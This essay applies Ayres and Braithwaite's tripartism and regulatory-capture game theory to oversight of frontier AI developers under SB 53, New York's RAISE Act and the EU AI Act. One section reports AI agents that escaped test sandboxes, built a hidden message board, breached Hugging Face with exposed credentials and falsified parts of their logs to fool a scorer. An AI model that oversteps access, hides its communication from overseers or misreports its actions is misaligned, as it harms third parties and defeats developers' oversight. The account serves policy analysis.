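# Tripartism and Third-Party Oversight of Frontier AI Developers

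## Frontier AI developers and the outsiders who watch them

Tripartism is a proposal in regulatory theory that Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, set out in 1991 and 1992. Regulation usually involves two parties, a government agency and the firm it supervises. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed adding a public interest group as a third party, with access to the regulator's information, a seat in negotiations and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence now have regulators and a growing number of outside watchers. Few of these watchers have a right to the regulator's information or a seat in negotiations, and even fewer can go to court.

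### Developers and their safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and discuss a diagnosis. Training a frontier model takes so much data and computing power that few companies can afford it.

Most of these companies publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will apply. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. Typically, a company commits that if tests show a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, it will hold the model back until certain protections are in place. The company itself chooses the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the protections are good enough.

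Outsiders can compare a company's framework with last year's and notice that a promise has been removed. Checking whether the company kept a promise is much harder, because the evidence is in test results, internal messages and activity logs, often from models that the company never releases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of California's governor, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It recommended protections for whistleblowers and third-party evaluators because both can reveal more than companies choose to disclose.

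### Persuasion first, sanctions behind it

Tripartism is part of a theory called responsive regulation, after Ayres and Braithwaite's 1992 book. Under this theory, a regulator starts with persuasion. It talks to the firm, explains the problem and allows time to fix it. If the firm stalls, the regulator sends a warning, then seeks civil penalties, then criminal ones, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid, wide at the bottom because most cases should end there. Persuasion uses fewer resources and preserves goodwill, but it works largely because the firm knows that penalties can follow. The regulator must also be able to check whether the firm has complied. After years of friendly talks, its officials may come to treat the firm's interests as their own, a problem called capture, which Ayres and Braithwaite designed tripartism to counter.

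### The laws and their enforcers

Three laws matter most for frontier AI developers. One is the European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies with the most powerful models must evaluate and secure those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

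California's law is *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the state's Attorney General enforces it through civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer that breaks its own framework now also breaks the law, which was not the case when frameworks were voluntary.

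The framework has to cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased models, the risks of using models inside the company, and the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. On third parties, the developer only has to describe its approach, and the wording does not require it to let an outside evaluator in. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must give a reason and keep the full text for five years.

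New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which repeats much of the Californian text. The governor signed the original on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will fund a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it. The state's attorney general can sue for penalties, but the act gives private parties no right to sue over violations.

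New York and California both set low penalties. The March amendment cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York can now fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, while California's cap is $1 million per violation. For a company just large enough to face the heavier duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, which is a little like requiring a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed, under the State of New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The EU has much stronger sanctions at the upper levels of the enforcement pyramid than either state.

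The two state laws give ordinary citizens a small role by letting anyone report a "critical safety incident". The office that receives the reports must review those from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Developers' reports are exempt from public-records requests, and outsiders will see only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

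### Who watches from outside

Safety raters grade developers' practices, mostly from published documents. The best known is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine companies twice a year in its AI Safety Index. Independent evaluators test a developer's models or review its safety claims, usually with access that the developer grants. The research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research both do this kind of work. Whistleblowers are current or former employees who disclose what they saw at work. They often know more than any other watcher and have more to lose. Civil society groups, such as the advocacy organisation Encode, campaign for laws, comment on companies' conduct and sometimes litigate.

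Some watchers have an official or semi-official role. The EU's Scientific Panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular model. Several developers have trustees or board committees that are supposed to act independently of management, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

Some proposals would give such groups a larger role outside enforcement. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, a study by Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) for the research organisation RAND, argues that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of AI in time. Under its proposals, companies would manage risks during development; purchasers, investors and insurers would reward safer developers; and employers, unions and community bodies would help keep society stable and trusting. The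 study considers only what is feasible under existing law, whereas tripartism requires a change in the law.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task on its own over many steps, using software tools. The main outside account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. It is based on six days of work at OpenAI, within a scope agreed with the company.

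The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, and let them fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack came from those 198.

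The agents' ability to communicate with each other was itself a failure of containment. On 8 July one of them began leaving messages in Artifactory as folder names that others could read. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board by 13 July. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They got onto the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, found Hugging Face users' credentials that someone had left exposed, and went further into the company's systems from there. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories.

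Accounts of the motive differ. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were after the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded five weeks later that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents already had a way to produce the flags, but they expected a checker to read their activity logs and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

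Accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the company in November 2026, says OpenAI claimed to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI's technical report gives a more complicated sequence. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer. On 19 July OpenAI's own monitoring flagged odd activity in its research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents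 breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) likewise reported that OpenAI saw the connection only after this contact. OpenAI therefore caught its agents misbehaving on its own, but needed Hugging Face's help to learn what they had done, a week after the attack had ended.

Earlier, in late May, a team inside OpenAI had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call let it continue. The public learned of these signals only afterwards. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

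The California Attorney General goes much further. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). METR and Redwood's investigation cannot settle the matter because its agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

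It is unclear whether OpenAI had to tell the state. SB 53 requires a report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, but most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm, with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that the law did not oblige OpenAI to report the attack, partly because it excludes safety evaluations of this kind. But the exclusion applies only to incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and only where the evaluation was designed to elicit that behaviour. ExploitGym tests hacking rather than this kind of deception. Agents did falsify parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the logs that Wijk and colleagues examined, though apparently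 to fool the scorer and not OpenAI's staff. It is debatable whether that counts as deceiving the developer, and whether it shows the "materially increased catastrophic risk" that the definition also requires. The developer makes that judgement first, and since the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether it filed one.

Hugging Face learned of the attack because it was the target. METR and Redwood saw the logs because OpenAI invited them in. The Attorney General had to use subpoenas, which by the state's account produced little that was not already public. None of the raters, advocacy groups or outside experts had a right of access.

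## Regulatory capture and why a third player could deter it

Regulators often get better results from firms they know well. An official who has visited the same factory for years can tell which violations matter there, and managers who trust that official are more likely to report a problem early. But the firm also has years to win the official over. Ayres and Braithwaite argue in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that the conditions that foster cooperation between a regulator and a firm also foster capture and corruption.

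A 1986 study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies by Braithwaite and his colleague Peter Grabosky found that agencies were more likely to cooperate with companies, and less likely to prosecute them, if the agencies supervised few companies, dealt with a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors or hired many inspectors from the industry. This pattern could be interpreted as good working relationships or as capture. Frontier AI already meets two of these conditions, since it is a single industry with only a handful of companies. A regulator looking for staff who understand frontier models will also find many of them working for the developers.

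The usual defences against capture are to rotate officials and to give them less discretion. Rotation discourages honest favours as well as dishonest ones, because officials have little reason to do a favour for a manager they will never see again. Limiting discretion has a different drawback: officials who must apply every rule as written cannot accept a better solution that the rules do not mention. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the long relationships and wide discretion, and to control capture another way.

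### The pollution game

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz 1984) describes regulation as a game between an agency that wants to cut pollution and a firm that wants to keep its costs down. The firm can comply in good faith or evade. The agency can be flexible, overlooking technical violations as long as the firm serves the law's purpose, or strict, enforcing every rule to the letter. The table shows the pollution removed each year and what the firm pays.

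| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

Two of the four outcomes come loosely from real cases in California. In one district, a firm changed its production process and cut emissions further, and more cheaply, than the legally required scrubber would have. In another, a firm fought the agency in court, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it badly. Scholz made up the figures for the other two outcomes. A firm that evades a flexible regulator misleads officials about its emissions and pays only $1 million. A firm that complies and then meets a strict regulator pays $1.5 million towards its new process and another $2.5 million for the scrubber.

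The firm saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes 25 more tons by being strict, regardless of what the other does. If they meet only once, the firm therefore evades and the regulator is strict, which removes 75 tons at a cost of $3 million. If both had cooperated, they would have removed 100 tons for $2 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The two sides can escape it if they keep meeting. Each can play "tit for tat", which means cooperating at first and then copying whatever the other side did last time. Evading now saves the firm $1 million but leads the other side to retaliate in the next round. The political scientist Robert Axelrod worked out how much the players must care about the future for this to work. With Scholz's figures, the next round must count for more than half as much as the present one. That weight depends on how patient each side is and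 how likely they are to meet again.

Most firms also need to believe that the regulator will punish cheats. Scholz cites a guess by Chester Bowles, who had worked in America's wartime price-control office. Bowles thought that about 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would always disobey. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the 5% was convincing.

### What capture does to the game

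The regulator in Scholz's model always wants to cut pollution. In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, the firm can change what the regulator wants by lobbying, a term they use for everything from written submissions and friendships to bribes.

They label the four payoffs T, R, P and S, from best to worst. T (temptation) is what a player gets by exploiting a cooperative opponent, and S (sucker) is what the exploited opponent gets. Each player gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both fight. To keep the algebra simple, they express the payoffs in money and give both sides the same four numbers.

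A captured regulator cares partly about the firm's payoff. The weight α (alpha) measures how much:

captured payoff = α × firm's payoff + (1 − α) × regulator's original payoff

At α = 0 the regulator ignores the firm's interests, and at α = 1 it considers only those interests. The value of α matters only when one side exploits the other, because their payoffs are equal when both cooperate or both fight.

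Suppose the firm evades. If the regulator lets it, the firm gets T and the regulator's original payoff is S, so the captured payoff is αT + (1 − α)S. If the regulator cracks down, it gets P. It will therefore tolerate cheating once αT + (1 − α)S is greater than P, which happens when

α > (P − S)/(T − S).

Now suppose the firm complies. If the regulator is strict anyway, its captured payoff is αS + (1 − α)T. If it is flexible, it gets R. It will therefore stop being needlessly harsh once αS + (1 − α)T is less than R, which happens when

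α > (T − R)/(T − S).

Ayres and Braithwaite use these results to distinguish three forms of capture. In inefficient capture, the firm and the regulator were cooperating, but the firm starts to cheat because the regulator no longer responds, and society is worse off. In zero-sum capture, they were fighting, and the regulator gives up while the firm keeps cheating. The firm gains and the public loses, and the public's loss is probably larger in cases such as pollution. Efficient capture also starts from a fight but ends in cooperation, because the regulator no longer wants to punish a firm that complies, and both sides gain.

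Some capture can be good in this game because the original regulator counts only the pollution removed and gives no weight to the firm's costs. A regulator with α = ½ cares equally about both and so seeks the largest total payoff. Efficient capture requires an α below ½ whenever steady cooperation beats taking turns to exploit each other, as it does in Scholz's game.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Ayres and Braithwaite. Let T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0. The regulator and the firm start out fighting, because neither cares enough about the future to sustain cooperation, and each gets 3. The firm can lobby, then chooses whether to comply, and the regulator responds. Lobbying reduces the firm's payoff by 2 per unit of α.

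Harmful capture, here of the zero-sum kind, requires an α of (3 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 0.6. It raises the firm's payoff from 3 to 5, and the lobbying costs 1.2, so the firm nets 0.8. Efficient capture requires an α of only (5 − 4)/(5 − 0) = 0.2. It raises the firm's payoff from 3 to 4, and the lobbying costs 0.4, so the firm nets 0.6. The firm therefore chooses harmful capture, even though this lowers the two sides' combined payoff from 6 to 5 and efficient capture would have raised it to 8.

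Tripartism would add a public interest group with powers including the right to enforce the law itself. Winning over the regulator would no longer be enough, because the group could punish the firm on its own. The firm would have to raise α to the same level in every guardian, using additional resources for each one.

| Guardians the firm must win over | Net gain from harmful capture | Net gain from efficient capture |
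|---|---|---|
| Regulator alone | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Regulator and one group | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Regulator and two groups | −1.6 | −0.2 |

With one group, harmful capture loses money and the firm chooses the efficient kind. This is the simplest case for tripartism. With two groups, neither kind is profitable, and the firm and its guardians keep fighting. Extra guardians can prevent useful cooperation as well as harmful deals. The right number depends on the payoffs and the price of lobbying, and nobody knows either for a real industry.

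If P − S is smaller than T − R, the thresholds reverse order, and the regulator starts tolerating cheating at a lower α than the one at which it stops being harsh. The firm then has no reason to pay for efficient capture, since a regulator sympathetic enough to stop being harsh would already let it cheat.

If the firm and the regulator had been cooperating at the start, harmful capture would have raised the firm's payoff by only 1, from 4 to 5, and cost 1.2. A firm has less to gain from capturing a regulator that already cooperates with it. Ayres and Braithwaite still expect inefficient capture to be the more common kind, because regulators cooperate far more often than they fight. A third of the 96 Australian agencies had brought no prosecutions in three years.

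### How well the premises hold

Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical" in the abstract of their 1991 article, *Tripartism*. Their later book lists many limits of the model, several of which matter for AI.

In the game, a firm has to buy capture, so raising the price makes capture rarer. But Ayres and Braithwaite concede that capture may cost the firm nothing. Officials may already believe that what is good for General Motors is good for America, or may notice that people who believe it get ahead. Similarly, an official who thinks the country must build the most capable AI before its rivals do may go easy on developers without any lobbying. Adding guardians does not deter this kind of capture, because the firm is not paying for it. A group with its own right to enforce could still act when the official does not, but only if it has a different outlook from the official's.

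Many officials also go easy on firms because they dislike conflict. Ayres and Braithwaite call this one of the most plausible explanations of capture, and Braithwaite's research on nursing homes suggested that some inspectors had left the industry for government because they wanted fewer worries. Tripartism works better against this cause of capture, because an official who lets a firm off to avoid a fight will now face one with the public interest group.

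The calculation also assumes that a group costs as much to capture as a regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite think this understates their case, because some activists can't be bought (their example is the consumer advocate Ralph Nader), and if one group sells out, its members can replace its leaders or start another. However, a small group that is short of money could be much cheaper to win over than a government agency. In the worked example, harmful capture would again be the firm's best choice if the group cost less than a quarter as much to capture as the regulator. On the other hand, a group that nobody can influence may also refuse to cooperate with a firm that complies.

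Tit for tat works only if each side can see what the other has done. In Scholz's example, the firm gets away with evasion by misleading the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that agencies rarely know how much pollution their decisions prevent, and that firms sometimes deliberately complicate matters or hide the evidence. Much of the information a regulator would need about a frontier AI developer is inside the company, as the early warning signs at OpenAI were before the attack on Hugging Face. Even an incorruptible group cannot punish a violation without access to such information.

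Tit for tat also requires the game to repeat. Frontier AI seems to meet this condition, since the same few developers keep releasing models and dealing with the same few regulators. But the regulator responds only after the firm has cheated once. Society can survive an extra year of pollution, but it may not be able to accept even one violation that leads to a catastrophe of the kind SB 53 is meant to prevent. In that case, threatening to punish the firm in the next round is a poor substitute for preventing the violation.

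Another unstated assumption is that the regulator can hurt the firm. A firm that is fighting its regulator can gain at most T − P by capturing it, the difference between cheating freely and being punished. If fines were the only punishment, California's low maximum would keep this difference small. A developer would have little reason to capture the officials who enforce such a law and more reason to lobby the legislature to keep the fines low. The EU's far higher maximum gives developers a much stronger motive to capture the enforcers. Some of the Australian data are consistent with this. Corruption seemed more likely in agencies that cooperated closely with an industry and also punished it regularly, though Ayres and Braithwaite call these data "highly speculative". Tougher penalties may therefore increase the need for a third player.

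Finally, firms do not always decide whether to obey a law by calculating what they would gain. Some break a law because they object to it in principle, and others because they are badly managed. Some obey it whatever it costs. In a survey of 358 directors of nursing at Australian nursing homes, 42% said that this was their owner's attitude to government standards. A third player also cannot deter a violation that nobody chose. For example, nothing in the public accounts suggests that OpenAI meant its agents to reach the internet. An outside group might have helped by spotting the weak containment early, but that has little to do with deterring capture.

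### A culture of reasonableness

Ayres and Braithwaite rely on norms as well as incentives to sustain useful cooperation. They want regulators to learn, through training and from colleagues, that it is wrong to be harsh with a cooperating firm and equally wrong to let a cheating firm off. Public interest groups would come to share these norms by working with officials and managers over a long period.

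Suppose, in the worked example, that an official who tolerates cheating loses 1 from colleagues' disapproval. The α needed for harmful capture rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the lobbying costs 1.6, and the firm nets 0.4. The firm still nets 0.6 from efficient capture, so it now prefers efficient capture even when it faces the regulator alone. Suppose also that officials and groups lose slightly more than 1 if they are harsh with a firm that has complied. They no longer want to be harsh, so the firm does not have to lobby them, and adding more groups does no damage.

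It is uncertain whether people can build such a culture. Ayres and Braithwaite cite research on American air and water pollution regulation, in which a lawyer for a public interest group described how much personal reputation mattered among people who would be dealing with one another for years. They also cite a study of the American wage and price freeze of 1971, which found that businesses and unions that made their case in person were twice as likely to get an accommodating response as those that wrote. But they admit that meeting face to face can make officials softer on cheats as well as on honest firms, and they count on the public interest group at the meeting to object when that happens. Few of the groups that watch AI developers regularly take part in such meetings, so most have had little chance to develop shared norms with regulators and companies.

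### How much influence developers have

There are good reasons to expect capture in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few companies, and it uses the danger of capture to warn against hasty regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, are wary of this kind of argument. They think people diagnose capture too readily and then too often conclude that the government should abolish the regulation. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the government scrapped or replaced the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm. They expect most capture to be weak, and the sensible response to weak capture is to reduce it.

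Carpenter and Moss also set a standard of proof for claims of regulatory capture. Anyone making such a claim should say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can challenge, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. For example, New York's decision to cut its maximum penalties suits developers, but that alone does not show that developers caused the cut or that the public interest required higher penalties.

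Developers are clearly trying to influence policy. AI companies and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to political groups affiliated with the industry ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports a jump in spending on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026.

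There is less evidence that the money works. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, followed a political fund that started with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. By October 2026 it had gone a quarter without reporting a new donation, and funds that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.

In Europe, the argument is about the Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and universities helped draft it. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the European Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory had already accused large technology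 companies of pressing the Commission to weaken the code, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. These are critics' accounts, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an academic study, also concludes that industry participation shaped the code significantly. This makes a reasonable case that developers had influence, but it does not establish that the public got a worse code, because companies also have knowledge that drafters need.

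Academic work on American AI policy has mostly described how capture could happen. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts about what capture would look like and how companies might achieve it. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports 27 known patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of major AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh’s *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Neither expert opinion nor news coverage can show how far the companies changed policy.

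The most systematic evidence casts doubt on one theory of capture, that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups once the paper adjusted for comment length, and they did not supply more technical information. The paper found little support for the theory that public comments alone allow this kind of capture. But it measured what companies submitted, not what officials did with it or what companies told them in private. The earlier research it reviews is mixed. Some studies found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. Another, covering 854 federal rules, found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases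 where they cited a comment.

Almost all of this evidence concerns elections and the writing of rules, whereas the capture game is about enforcing existing rules. The laws are so new that there is hardly any record of enforcement yet. The California Attorney General's decision to sue OpenAI in November is not what one would expect from a captured regulator.

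## What tripartism requires and how it differs from consultation and auditing

Tripartism gives a public interest group three broad rights. Ayres and Braithwaite want every member of the group, not only its leaders, to have access to all the regulator's information, and they want the group to take part when the regulator and the firm negotiate a deal. The group also has the same standing to sue or prosecute as the regulator, so it can bring a case that the regulator would rather drop.

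In the simplest version, the state or a council of public interest groups picks one group for each area of regulation, and that group elects a representative. Adding only one seat keeps the talks short. Ayres and Braithwaite intend this version for enforcing existing rules and think that writing new ones would need a wider range of participants.

### Why a group needs all three rights

A group without information cannot tell whether a firm is complying or evading. In the worked example of capture, an uncaptured regulator's payoff from being strict is 5 if the firm complies and 3 if it evades, while its payoff from being flexible is 4 if the firm complies and 0 if it evades. Suppose a group has the same payoffs and thinks the firm is complying with probability p. Its average payoff is 5p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 2p, from being strict and 4p from being flexible. Being strict has the higher payoff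 at every value of p, so a group that knows nothing about the firm's conduct should always be strict.

A group that can see what the firm did last time can instead play tit for tat, cooperating if the firm complied and punishing it if it cheated. With poor information, the group will sometimes punish a firm that complied or let off one that cheated, and both mistakes give the firm less reason to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore suspect that many public interest groups seem unreasonable because regulators shut them out.

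A seat in the negotiations matters because most regulatory problems have several linked parts, and people who talk to one another can adjust those parts together. Suppose there are two workable pollution plans, ABCD and WXYZ. An environmental group campaigns for the first because it likes A and B, while the industry lobbies for the second because it likes Y and Z. Politicians may compromise on ABYZ, which does not work. In a meeting, both sides might have seen this quickly. Also, if the group learns of a plan too late, the firm may already have paid for new equipment when a public protest forces the regulator to demand something else.

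Including a group in the negotiations also changes the bargaining. Suppose the law requires a firm to cut pollution by 100 tons. The firm offers 60, an honest regulator asks for 100, and they settle halfway, at 80. If an equally powerful group joins in and asks for 130, the midpoint between the highest and lowest demands rises to 95, which is closer to what the law requires. The group would have to ask for more than 180 to move the midpoint further from 100 than 80 is.

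Ayres and Braithwaite prefer this early participation to lawsuits, which cost more and come after the important choices. But they think nobody will take the group's views seriously unless it can go to court. Otherwise, the regulator and the firm can listen to the group and then do what they had already agreed. A deal that overlooks a violation may not hold if the group can challenge it in court. The right to sue can also help a regulator stay on good terms with a firm it has to punish, since the regulator can point out that the group would go to court if the regulator did nothing.

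Tripartism was proposed in response to about twenty years of American experience. Groups that feared regulatory capture had sued to narrow officials' discretion, and judges often agreed with them. Difficult decisions stalled, and power inside the agencies moved from people who wanted policies to work to people who could defend them in court. Tripartism would leave officials their discretion and let such a group watch them use it.

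Ayres and Braithwaite say tripartism will fail if the weaker party has no power base or source of information. They want the state to help weaker groups pay for technical and legal advice, although such funding is not part of the definition of tripartism.

### The elected safety representative

A simple case of tripartism is a unionized factory whose workers elect a safety representative. The representative accompanies the government inspector on the same terms as the company's safety officer. If the inspector finds a metal press without a guard, the representative asks questions at the closing meeting and receives the inspection report and any later letters.

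Suppose the inspector accepts the company's promise to fit a guard within six months. The representative can object at the meeting. If the inspector still refuses to shut the press down or prosecute, the representative can do so with the same standing as the inspector. If everyone agrees to the six months, the workers will know whether the guard arrives because they use the press every day, whereas the inspector may not return for a year.

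Most Australian states had introduced something close to this by the early 1990s. Victoria had 14,000 health and safety representatives and 200 government inspectors. Ayres and Braithwaite did not expect many representatives to take their own employers to court, and thought lawyers employed by unions would probably have to do it. Representatives in workplaces without a union would need another source of legal and technical help.

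### Evidence from workplace safety

Most research on workers' role in safety enforcement covers arrangements weaker than full tripartism. In the United States, employees can request an inspection by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They can also accompany the inspector, attend the meetings before and after the inspection, and take part in administrative proceedings, but they do not have OSHA's power to penalise the employer.

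In a 1988 study that Ayres and Braithwaite discuss at length, Joseph Rees looked at an OSHA programme in which committees of workers and managers inspected their own sites. The programme's designers estimated that enforcing OSHA's rules could prevent only 40 to 60% of the injuries that led to lost working time. The committees could deal with hazards that no rule covered, and their members told Rees that they usually agreed on a solution quickly. But in serious disputes, managers refused to make changes unless the workers could show that the rules required them. The workers could ask OSHA to decide, but they sometimes deferred to managers who gave no reasons. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that weak or apathetic groups were a bigger problem for tripartism than overzealous ones.

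Scholz, who had devised the pollution game, reported a less favourable result in 1991, when he compared how well enforcement prevented injuries in 34 American states. Enforcement worked better in states that concentrated strict measures on the worst employers, and worse in states where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted the second finding because Scholz measured involvement by the number of complaints per worker. Workers may complain more because enforcement is already failing, and a right to complain is much weaker than a right to take part in negotiations. Scholz himself suggested that workers with no continuing say treat each complaint as their only chance and press for the strictest response. These objections are fair, but discounting the finding does not provide evidence for tripartism.

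Later studies compared workplaces with and without unions. *Enforcing OSHA* (Weil, 1991) used data on American manufacturing in 1985. Unionised plants were more likely to be inspected and to have a worker representative present, and they had more violations and higher penalties. Unions may not explain these differences, because dangerous plants may attract both unions and inspectors.

Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* (2022), avoided this problem by comparing workplaces where workers narrowly voted for a union with those where they narrowly voted against one. The two groups should be much alike, so later differences are probably due to the union. Their sample had 31,052 workplaces with elections between 1985 and 2009. A narrow win led to about 7.2 more inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces, compared with an average of 30. A union representative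 was also 27 percentage points more likely to be present at an inspection, and OSHA cited about 2.2 more violations a year per 100 workplaces.

The additional inspections came from complaints rather than from the visits that OSHA schedules centrally, as one would expect if unions were the cause. The result calls for some caution because the pattern of votes suggests that unions or employers influenced the outcome of some very close elections, although Sojourner and Yang adjusted for each workplace's earlier record. The increase in enforcement also appeared only where the union won with 55% of the vote or less.

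All these workers have the right to accompany an inspector, but Sojourner and Yang found that they rarely used it without a union. This supports the view that a legal right is not enough without an organisation to exercise it.

It is harder to show that the extra enforcement made anyone safer. Sojourner and Yang found no clear change in injuries, but their records missed most workplace deaths. Violation counts don't settle the question either, because they depend on how hard inspectors look as well as how dangerous the site is. Safety+Health's *Report links construction unions to safer worksites* describes a study of more than 37,000 inspections in 2019, in which union sites had 34% fewer violations per inspection. Those sites may have been safer, but the inspections may also have differed.

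The best evidence on injuries comes from coal mining. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) studied American underground mines from 1993 to 2010, adjusting for factors such as geology and mining method. Unionised mines had 14 to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83% fewer deaths than non-union mines. They also reported more minor injuries, probably because non-union mines left more of theirs unreported. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s found no such benefit, though their data and methods were weaker.

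The miners' union had safety committees that made their own inspections, accompanied government inspectors, attended meetings and followed the companies' appeals. Their contract with employers also let the committees shut down a dangerous section of a mine. This power gave them a way to act when talks failed, though it was not a right to prosecute. The study cannot separate the effect of this power from that of training or anything else the union did.

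*What Unions Do for Regulation* (Morantz, 2017), a wider review, found the same split between serious and minor injuries. Studies that count deaths and severe injuries usually find that unions improve safety, while studies that count every reported injury tend not to. The review also found that safety representatives and committees generally achieve little without union support. Sweden is a partial exception, because its regional representatives have improved safety in small firms with little union presence, although national unions arrange their appointment.

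This is good evidence that an organised third party increases enforcement, and weaker evidence that it prevents serious harm. It does not directly test whether a third party deters capture. Workers also have advantages that few outsiders have in AI. They are on site every day, can often see the hazard, and are the people at risk from it.

### Arrangements that resemble tripartism

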